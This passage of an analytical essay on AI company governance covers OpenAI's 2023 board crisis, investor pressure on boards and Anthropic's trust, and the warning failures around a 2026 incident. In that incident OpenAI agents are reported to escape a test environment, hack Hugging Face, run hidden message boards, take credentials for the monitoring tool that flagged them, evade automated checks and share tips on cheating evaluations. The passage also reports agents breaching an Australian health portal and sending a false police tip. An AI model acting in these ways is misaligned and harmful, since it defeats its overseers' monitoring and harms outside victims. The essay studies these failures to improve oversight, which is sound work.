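In the days after the firing, people speculated that OpenAI had made a frightening discovery. Musk publicly wondered what had scared Sutskever enough to fire Altman. Toner has since denied that any technical advance prompted the decision, and nothing in the testimony suggests one did.

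The investigation Altman had agreed to came to a similar conclusion. Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, which finished its work in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Altman then rejoined the board, along with three new directors.

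There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this review. OpenAI never released a written report, though many employees had expected one, so outsiders cannot compare the summary with the evidence. Altman later recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, but a person involved disputed this. Taylor and Summers also owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence but felt too removed from the process to judge the investigation.

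Murati's testimony also supports the view that the dispute was mostly about candour. She said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". Her central complaint was that he told different people opposite things.

In oversight, however, candour and safety are hard to separate. Suppose a CEO wrongly tells a colleague that a model doesn't need a safety review. If the model is harmless, this is only a management problem, but nobody knows whether it is harmless until someone reviews it. A board that gets its information from the CEO has the same problem with every model. The directors could therefore have had a serious safety reason to fire Altman even if no model OpenAI had released was dangerous.

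This argument is also limited, because most chief executives sometimes leave things out or tell people what they want to hear, and a board that treated every omission as a threat to safety would never keep a CEO for long. The witnesses disagreed about whether Altman's conduct went far beyond that.

The trial of Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether Altman had misled the board or whether the directors had been right to fire him. On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued after the statute of limitations expired. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The court therefore did not have to decide either question. Musk's suit was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, and the firing was only part of the background.

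### Which layers failed, and how

Before the firing, the main problem was sequential dependence, meaning that a failure at one step could cause later safeguards to fail. According to the former directors, Altman's statements affected whether Murati sent a model to the Deployment Safety Board for review, what the directors believed about approvals, and what one director believed about another. If their account is right, Altman was also a common cause of failure, because his unreliable statements could undermine both the Deployment Safety Board's reviews and the directors' oversight.

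The board was largely responsible for its own mistakes during the crisis. Nobody outside forced it to rely on second-hand stories, skip the interviews or say so little in public. But its dependence on Altman may have contributed. To check the memo, directors would have had to question people who worked for Altman, and any of them might have told him. Sutskever had kept the memo secret for that reason. Secrecy allowed the board to act, but it also made it harder for the board to find out whether it was right and left it with few allies when the news broke.

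After the firing, the same threat, that the company would dissolve into Microsoft, pushed employees, executives and one of the four directors in the same direction within three days. Only about 25 employees didn't sign the letter, so unless the safety teams were tiny, many of their members must have signed it. The board might have expected these people to value its oversight most. They may well have been right to sign if they thought the alternative was worse, but their signing left the board without a separate source of support inside the company.

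External evaluators played no visible part in the crisis. The dispute was about what executives had told each other and the board, and testing a model would not have revealed that.

One protection that worked more than once was getting information from a source other than the person responsible for passing it on. Toner asked for proof of the approvals, an employee told a director about India, and Murati called Kwon before accepting what she had heard. These checks took little effort and worked even though the board was inexperienced and the company was in a hurry. But they depended on individuals who happened to be curious or worried, and none of them gave the board a way to withstand what followed when it finally acted.

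## What investors can do to a board or trust

Investors can influence a board or trust by means other than voting. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023, but its offer to hire the company's staff helped reverse the board's decision to remove Sam Altman as CEO within five days.

### How money reaches each layer

| Route | How it works | Layers it affects most directly |
| --- | --- | --- |
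| Voting rights | Shareholders elect directors or change the rules that protect a trust | Board, mission guardian |
| The next funding round | Investors and suppliers can refuse more money or attach conditions to it | Board, mission guardian |
| Staff paid in shares | A costly delay makes employees poorer | Safety team, advisory group |
| Directors' own holdings | Directors own part of the company or of firms that sell to it | Board, board-level safety committee |
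| A listed share price | Anyone can see at once what investors think of a decision | Board, and everyone who owns shares |

External evaluators mostly feel these pressures second-hand, through the managers who hire them.

Investors have leverage even over people they can't vote out, because the company needs money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, with about $70.7 billion of that due in the twelve months after September 2026. Some of its funding has come with conditions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Google could tie $30 billion to revenue targets. Under terms like these, a company that delays a profitable model could lose funding as well as sales. But Zinner points out that suppliers' contractual rights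 don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

Being paid in shares affects the people who do safety work. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites a law review note that describes employees paid this way as "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about a company's social mission. This may be too simple, since a safety researcher who thinks an accident would ruin the company has a financial reason to be careful. But the gains from a launch come soon and are fairly certain, while an accident may never happen.

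Directors can have a financial interest in a company's decisions without owning its shares. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics of the company, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold shares in the chipmaker Cerebras. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras in about December 2025. Shareholders in a chip supplier gain when OpenAI buys more computing power from it, whatever happens to OpenAI's own value.

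A stock market listing makes it easier for investors to see how much money a company gives up by being cautious. Anthropic must now publish results every quarter for people who expect a return, and Vonk (2026) observes in *Anthropic goes public* that nobody knows how it will balance profit and mission when growth disappoints. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. 凤凰网 reports that this protects them from lawsuits by investors angry about a safety decision. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the same status could lead some investors to value the shares less. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its training delay, but the delay was only six weeks, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a long one.

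### OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its restructuring. In October 2025 they agreed to let it turn its business into a public benefit corporation and prepare for a stock market listing. In return, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, and investors have no vote that could end that control.

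Investors' interests can still reach the Foundation through its directors. Nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board, including David Vélez and Robin Vince, finance executives who joined in July. The memorandum with California required the Foundation to add, within a year, a director who wasn't on the company's board. Paul Christiano's appointment on September 9, 2026 met that requirement about six weeks before the deadline. He joined Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, as the second such director.

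*OpenAI Report Card* calls the result "the bare minimum" and, because Christiano's appointment came soon after the Hugging Face breach, suggests that it was partly public relations. OpenAI's motive probably matters less than what Christiano can do in the post. Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results."

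Overlapping boards have one advantage, since directors of the company learn things that directors of a separate charity might not. The board that fired Altman in 2023 badly lacked information. Christiano and Kolter are freer from the company's commercial concerns, but as observers on its board they depend more on what others choose to tell them. The overlap therefore reduces sequential dependence but exposes the Foundation to the same pressures as the company board it is meant to control. Even if the boards were entirely separate, the Foundation's shares would give it a financial interest in the company's success.

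The safety committee has strong formal power to halt a release, but its few part-time directors can use that power well only if they have staff to investigate for them. The memorandum requires the Foundation to provide enough people and resources. The Not For Private Gain coalition, which campaigned over the restructuring, has questioned whether the Foundation does.

The agreements may not be permanent. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list at a reasonable valuation, "it wouldn't surprise me" if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreements. If the attorneys general agreed, investors would have changed the guardian's powers by offering less for the shares, without casting a vote.

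### Anthropic's trust before and after the listing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could at first elect one of five directors, and it gained more seats as time passed and the company raised money. It reached a majority in April 2026 when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to an announcement quoted by the business ethicist Ewan Kingston. Jay Kreps, a director the trust had chosen, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October.

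From the start, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues called "a kind of failsafe". The required majority, reportedly 85%, was to rise over time as the technology grew more powerful. Anthropic's charter contained no such provision when loops read it in October 2026, which suggested that the provision was in the unpublished trust agreement.

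AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, warned early on that a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might control enough shares to reach the threshold. It also argued that investors might never need to vote, because the threat of a vote alone could stop the trustees from acting against investors' interests.

The November 2026 listing changed who could carry out that threat. Anthropic now has five classes of share.

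| Share class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | Together, 49.9% of general votes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of the seven directors |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners; Anthropic's charitable fund | Nothing, except where the law requires it |
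| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |

Before the listing, investors with preferred shares elected their own director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Shareholders now fill that seat and the two others that the trust doesn't control by general vote, so the founders can decide all three. Public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

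If the override counts votes in the same way, outside investors can no longer use it unless the founders agree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as letting the founders overrule the trust with the employees' support. Control of the override seems to have passed from outside investors to the founders and employees. This protects the trust from outside investors, but it gives managers more power over the trust that is supposed to check their decisions, and the employees who might support them are also paid in shares.

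The founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price of $83, though each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Their special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. Ordinary shareholders would then control the general votes, and the investors' threat could return.

The listing also made Anthropic less dependent on its next funding round. Zinner reports that the company expects to net about $117 billion from the public offering and a private sale alongside it, which is more than its spending commitments due within a year, so it could probably afford a delay of several months. According to Vonk, the founders reserved the right in their letter to investors to move more slowly for safety, even if that put the company at a competitive disadvantage. Mowshowitz thought the filing as a whole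 downplayed how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

One possible sign of the trust's influence is that trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos, a model with dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic did so, but its managers may have wanted the same thing. The founders' letter cites a model they held back because of its hacking abilities as an example of their own restraint. Better evidence would be a case in which the trustees got Anthropic to do something expensive that its managers opposed.

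The trustees might also not know when to ask. In late October they were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former central banker and a physicist. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees would probably have to rely on Anthropic's safety team or outside experts to decide that a model needs more work.

### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

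Many critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little, because investors, founders and staff will wear them down. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, because nobody can remove them for bad judgement or tie bonuses to a goal as open-ended as humanity's benefit. Guardians can then harm investors and also defeat their own purpose, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

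Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. The two sides settled their disagreements in private for about twenty years.

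In July 2021 the directors of Ben & Jerry's announced, over the objections of its parent company, Unilever, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever let the Israeli company keep selling the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors had wanted.

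Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors did the same in 2023. Altman kept the job, and several safety-minded researchers later left. Anthropic's arrangement looks more workable to Fried and Reiter because investors have a "kill switch". Fried told Gioino that if investors strongly disliked the trustees' plans, "I expect the guardians will back off". AI Lab Watch worries about this same effect, which Fried and Reiter consider good.

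The evidence is slim, because Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have had guardians of this kind. Fried has also been an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to one of these conflicts. The ice cream case may instead show that the directors had too little power, since Unilever defeated them by controlling the business. OpenAI's directors also lacked power in practice. They could legally fire the CEO but had no way to keep the staff. An override would not have solved that problem, although it might have discouraged the directors from trying to fire him.

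Fried and Reiter accept that a kill switch makes guardians less able to protect the public. They also warn that guardians at one or two companies will do little good if rivals without guardians take the opportunities those companies turn down. This warning is strong for harms that any company could cause, but weaker when the danger comes from a flaw in one model, because delaying that model prevents harm even if rivals carry on.

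### A six-month delay

Suppose a trust concludes that a profitable new model needs six more months of safety work. The directors it elected are willing to vote for the delay. Investors can override the trust, and they will do so if the delay would cost them more than 6% of the company's value. (The numbers are invented.) If each month of delay costs c percent, the longest delay the trust can get is

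6 ÷ c months

When rivals are far behind, each month of delay might cost 0.5%, so a six-month delay would cost 3% and the trust would get it. When a rival is about to launch a similar model, each month might cost 3%, because customers would switch. Six months would then cost 18%, and trustees who wanted to keep their powers could ask for only two months.

The model is equally dangerous in both cases, but the trust gets a third as much time when competition is close. The safety team and outside evaluators are also most likely to be rushed then. The strongest reason to worry about an investor override is therefore that it exposes the trust to race pressure, the common cause that already weakens the other layers. In the earlier worked example, protecting one layer from pressure did more good than adding another exposed one, and an override removes that protection.

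Fried and Reiter could reply that removing the override wouldn't produce the other four months of safety work. If the trust insisted on all six, employees might see their shares fall by 18% and leave for the rival, as OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors might refuse to provide more money. The trust could end up overseeing a company that no longer mattered, which would be worse than getting only two months of safety work.

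Which side is right depends on how people outside the trust would react. Unlike OpenAI's board in 2023, a trust could publish its reasons, with supporting test results, and might then keep most of the staff. A company with plenty of cash could also go six months without investors' support. If the staff stayed and the cash lasted, a trust that investors couldn't remove would do better than a removable one. Otherwise, ending the override would take away only one of the investors' means of pressure and might make them more likely to use the others.

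Since Anthropic's listing, public shareholders can't vote to stop the delay, so the decision would rest mostly with the founders. An 18% fall would cost each of them about $3.6 billion on paper, including $0.7 billion from the fifth they have pledged to keep. They might accept that loss if they shared the trustees' fears, but if they thought the model was safe, the trust would be opposing the people best placed to overrule it.

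OpenAI's safety committee could order the same delay without a vote of the company's board, and investors could not vote the committee out. They would have to apply pressure through staff, funding, a planned listing or the directors who sit on both boards. OpenAI therefore has the stronger formal protection against investors, while Anthropic has more separation between the people on its board and those in its trust.

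### Investors with stakes in several rivals

Some large investors own parts of competing AI companies. Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI, and Google, which owns Google DeepMind, were two of the seven companies that bought Anthropic shares in the private sale. The others were the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Micron, and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. After the listing, before a small dilution from extra shares, Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic and Amazon owned 14.6%.

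In theory, investors who own shares in rival AI companies should want those companies to race less. If Google takes $1 of profit from Anthropic, it loses about 13 cents through its Anthropic shares, so it gains only about 87 cents. An investor with equal stakes in two rivals gains nothing when one takes a customer from the other. Such an investor would also lose on both stakes if an accident at one company damaged the whole industry, so it has more reason to want both to be careful.

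But many of these shareholders are also suppliers. Broadcom provides Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it loans to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of its shares. A chip company may not care which AI developer wins and still want all of them to keep buying chips. It would lose sales if they all slowed down together, as many safety advocates want them to.

Shared investors could therefore reduce rivalry between companies while pressing all of them to keep growing. They could also link the companies' finances. If a supplier that funded several companies ran short of money, the boards and guardians at all of them might find delays harder to afford at the same time.

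Both effects may be small. The shares that these seven companies bought in the private sale carry no general voting rights, and a 13% stake only slightly reduces Google's reward for beating Anthropic. There seems to be no public record of a shared investor asking an AI company to slow down or speed up. The contracts matter more for now, because they can make funding depend on revenue or chip deliveries even if no investor makes a request.

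## How safety warnings fail to reach those who can act

Even a director who is safe from investors has to hear about a danger before acting on it. At a frontier AI company, a warning usually starts with a tester or an automated monitor. Staff on duty judge how serious it is, and executives decide what to do. The directors' safety committee may hear about it later, followed by regulators and the public. The warning can get lost at any of these steps. Before the 2023 crisis, OpenAI's directors learned of a skipped safety review only by chance. In July 2026, the company had a far more serious incident after staff had seen several warning signs.

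### Six weeks of warning signs

During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team notices an AI agent exchanging messages with others and agents reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI intended |
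| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After agents crash an internal service, staff discover that an intruder had taken control of it, and start repairs |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and contained an intrusion |
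| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own network |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects that activity to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its models' role to the public |

OpenAI published two accounts on August 26 that differ in an important word. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have" done so.

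### From the first sighting to the restart

A warning can fail to reach anyone because no monitor was running to raise it. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

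Models can also attack the tools that monitor them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents obtained credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. It also reports a finding by the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research that the agents evaded automated checks but put less effort into avoiding humans.

In this case, people did see signs of trouble. A team noticed the agents' behaviour in late May, but it isn't publicly known whom they told, if anyone. The staff on call on June 27 established that agents in a hacking test were leaving each other messages and using an internal service to move around the network. They still advised letting the test run, and OpenAI hasn't published their reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's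 report contains essentially no employee reasoning.

The clearest break in communication came on July 5 and 6. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise that the agents had a message board, although on-call staff had known about it for more than a week. The leaders fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the repairs unintentionally wiped the agents' messages. Tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

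The leaders who handled the July 5 incident may have made a sensible decision given what they knew. They seem to have thought they were dealing with damaged software. If they had also known about the May sighting and the June alert, they would have had evidence of something that kept coming back.

### What executives heard

Some warnings did reach top executives. Months before the breach, two employees emailed them that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) in The New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the article's next lines, in which the workers said that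 the company added no security measures in response. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traces internal complaints about security back to before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022.

Companies get many internal warnings, and reporters hear about the ones that come true. These employees were still right about a specific problem, because OpenAI later admitted that its reasoning monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the breach. Their warning reached people with the power to act on it, so the failure was in what those people decided.

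### What the safety committee heard

On paper, safety decisions at OpenAI go through the Safety Advisory Group to the company's leaders, and the directors' Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The process mainly concerns how dangerous a model's abilities are and what safeguards it needs. It isn't clear that an agent doing something strange during a test would start it. The model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no launch decision would have brought it to the directors.

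The committee did have authority over such a model, since its remit covers development as well as release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). But directors can do little with authority over testing if they don't know that a test has gone wrong.

It is mostly unknown when the advisory group and the committee found out. In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on its new controls, so the committee knew something by then. OpenAI had connected its models to the breach only the day before, so either the briefings had started earlier or "regularly" described a plan. On July 28 it promised to take its completed review to both the committee and the advisory group. The August report says the investigation and repairs had been through OpenAI's "established safety governance processes" and names the two bodies, but it doesn't say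 when either first heard of the problem.

There seems to be no public record of whether anyone told either body about the May sighting, the June alert or the damage found on July 5. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain this in its first annual report on its mission. If the committee knew and let the tests resume, its judgement failed, but if it didn't know, it had no reason to use its power to halt a model.

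The committee has used its power when a model did come before it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had also held up models many other times by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. However, these were reviews of planned releases.

A committee of part-time directors can help only with dangers that build up slowly. The June 27 alert came 14 days before the intrusion, so the directors would still have heard in time if on-call staff had taken a week to tell executives and executives had taken nearly another week to tell the committee. But if the first sign had been the agents' return to the internet on July 8, both steps would have had to happen within three days, with time left for the directors to meet and decide. For fast-moving dangers, the people on duty need permission to stop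 a test themselves.

### What governments heard

California's frontier AI law requires the largest developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to KQED, the law didn't apply to the Hugging Face breach because it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Reporting an incident to the state also doesn't inform the public.

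Even without those limits, the 15-day deadline would have made little difference once OpenAI knew about the breach. Counting from July 20, the report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after the company disclosed the breach publicly. The law could have helped only if it had covered the earlier signs. A report on the late-May sighting would have been due around June 10, a month before the intrusion. A report on the June alert would have been due on July 12, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face.

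A threshold based on harm leaves out near misses, which give warning while there is still time to act. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that it was strong but the work wasn't finished. There is a case for some threshold, because an office that received a report of every model caught cheating on a test would soon struggle to pick out the serious reports.

European rules are stricter but may have a similar gap. The EU's AI Act gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe. The Next Web points out that these duties begin when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's research prototype was never on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved in the breach, was a commercial product by the time OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the duties might apply to its share of the damage.

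An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, KQED reported, but it isn't clear when. The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had told federal authorities, but the FBI declined to comment and OpenAI did not reply.

Governments and the public also heard late about other incidents. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. In July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* reports that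 the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Neither incident seems to have done much damage, so a law that requires reports only of death, injury or catastrophe would probably not have covered either. The right response to the police complaint depends on what caused the two-month delay. Anthropic needs better monitoring if it took most of that time to notice the tip, or a rule about whom to tell and when if it noticed quickly but waited to tell the police.

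OpenAI also kept quiet about an incident in which its agents used DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers, for about two months to swap tips on cheating in their evaluations. Company officials had known for weeks when Reuters broke the story on September 4, according to The Next Web. Unnamed employees said that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied only that company lawyers had applied pressure (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and it refused to answer, according to one of them.

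OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour. That is fair for small incidents, but the company didn't need a standard to answer a direct question from Congress. Other companies may commonly stay silent too. Anthropic and Meta disclosed only in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

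### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and told the police and the public before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI took a week to find out. Hugging Face's security team was an unplanned but independent layer of protection, because the company had no part in OpenAI's launch schedule and didn't rely on OpenAI's staff to pass on information.

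Hugging Face's announcement may not have been needed to identify the culprit. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert on July 19, and the next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They would probably have contacted Hugging Face even without the announcement. But Hugging Face was able to confirm the connection from its records within hours because it had already replaced two of the same credentials.

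Victims are an unreliable safeguard because they can notice an intrusion only once it has begun. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff, but many victims lack the skill or context to recognise an intrusion. The volunteers who ran DseWiki began deleting the agents' pages in June, but the public learned what was happening only after outside researchers investigated in late August. In Philadelphia, the false tip was marked as spam.

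### Why the test kept running

OpenAI's own explanation is mostly about unclear thresholds. Its report says that this kind of behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". A hacking alert from a hacking test is also easy to dismiss, because agents are supposed to be attacking something. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Staff who have seen a lot of odd behaviour without serious consequences may come to regard it as normal, the kind of drift Rasmussen described.

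OpenAI's remedies fit this explanation. The company is writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

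The higher thresholds were also unclear. In February, critics said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models*). After the breach, in which models worked independently for days, OpenAI didn't answer when Fortune asked whether they had reached the Critical threshold.

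Overload is a plausible cause, but there is less evidence for it. In an invented example, a company runs 20,000 tests a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in every thousand, giving staff 20 false alarms a day, or about 600 a month. If there were also one real emergency a month, each alert would have about a 1 in 600 chance of being real, and tired staff would start to dismiss alerts without investigating them. OpenAI's alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, when fewer people are usually at work. But OpenAI hasn't said how many people were on duty or what else they were dealing with, and the staff who handled the June alert did investigate it.

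The third possible explanation is that people had reasons to keep the tests running. The executives' reply to the two employees is direct evidence of this, and OpenAI restarted its tests only two days after finding that an intruder had controlled an internal service. The deadline better explains the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, than those of the prototype that led the attack, which had no release date to meet. The company also needs the results of hacking tests to decide what safeguards a model should have, and someone on call could have let the test run for that reason alone.

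Unclear thresholds probably explain much of what happened on June 27 and July 5. This is also the least embarrassing explanation for OpenAI, which supplied most of the evidence for it. It can't account for the response to the emails, which described the problem plainly. Unclear thresholds and managers' desire to finish the tests also reinforce each other. When the rules are vague, whoever is on duty has to decide, and someone who knows that managers want the tests finished will be more inclined to let them run.

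Official inquiries could fill some of these gaps. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating. It warns that talk of "rogue" agents draws attention away from decisions managers made. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrated on the agents, and mostly on the week that began with the restart. To find out why the warnings went no further, investigators would need the on-call staff's messages from June 27 and the name of whoever approved the restart on July 7.

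## Management's power over internal safety staff

The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach were writing to people with power over their jobs. Executives decide what safety staff work on, how much computing power they get, whom they report to and whether they keep their jobs. A safety team can argue with management, but this control means it isn't independent.

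When managers weaken the internal safety team, they also weaken checks they don't control, because directors and outside evaluators rely on what the team's staff know. Evaluators, for instance, need someone inside the company to tell them which records exist and which tests gave odd results. If managers shrink the team or break it up, a board committee that can halt a release keeps that power but may lose the people who would tell it when to use it.

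Managers can weaken a safety team without meaning to. A manager who moves three safety researchers to a late product may only want to finish the product. Rasmussen's prediction about safety departments under economic pressure could come true in this way.

### Four reorganisations at OpenAI

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI broke up three teams that worked on safety or on the company's mission. It reportedly broke up a fourth in July 2026.

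| Team | Its subject | When it closed | Explanation | Where the work went |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superalignment | Controlling AI far more capable than people | May 2024 | To spread the work across research | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Whether OpenAI and society were prepared for advanced AI | October 2024 | Coincided with its leader's departure | Other teams; economic research went to the chief economist |
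| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission inside and outside it | February 2026 | Routine reorganisation | Other teams |
| Preparedness | Catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models | July 2026, which OpenAI disputes | Streamlining | Senior staff in existing teams, divided by subject |

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be spent over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities and accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". Earlier that month the magazine reported, citing people familiar with the team, that managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that it never received anything close to the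 promised share.

The computing promise matters more than the closure. A team that studies large models can't do much without computers to run them on, so managers could limit its work by restricting its computing power, while its name, staff and public mission stayed the same. A director who looked only at the organisation chart would not have noticed the restriction.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's departure by defending the company's record in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. He said OpenAI had called for international governance of advanced AI before such calls were popular and had helped pioneer the science of testing AI systems for catastrophic risks.

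Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team closed five months later (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Brundage's job had narrowed over the years, and he complained of increasingly tight limits on what he could publish. Meyer reports that OpenAI offered to support his work after he left with funding, computing credits and early access to models. Brundage hadn't decided whether to accept, because the offers "may compromise the reality and/or perception of independence". Staff who remain depend on OpenAI for all of these things and for their salaries.

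Mission Alignment was much smaller, with six or seven people, and did little model testing. Platformer reported that its leader, Josh Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". He had left the company by August.

None of this proves that OpenAI does less safety work than before. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI. He also said that other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running account of the trial. That leaves open what happened to the rest of the research, and the number of staff doesn't measure their computing power or authority.

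### The dispute over Preparedness

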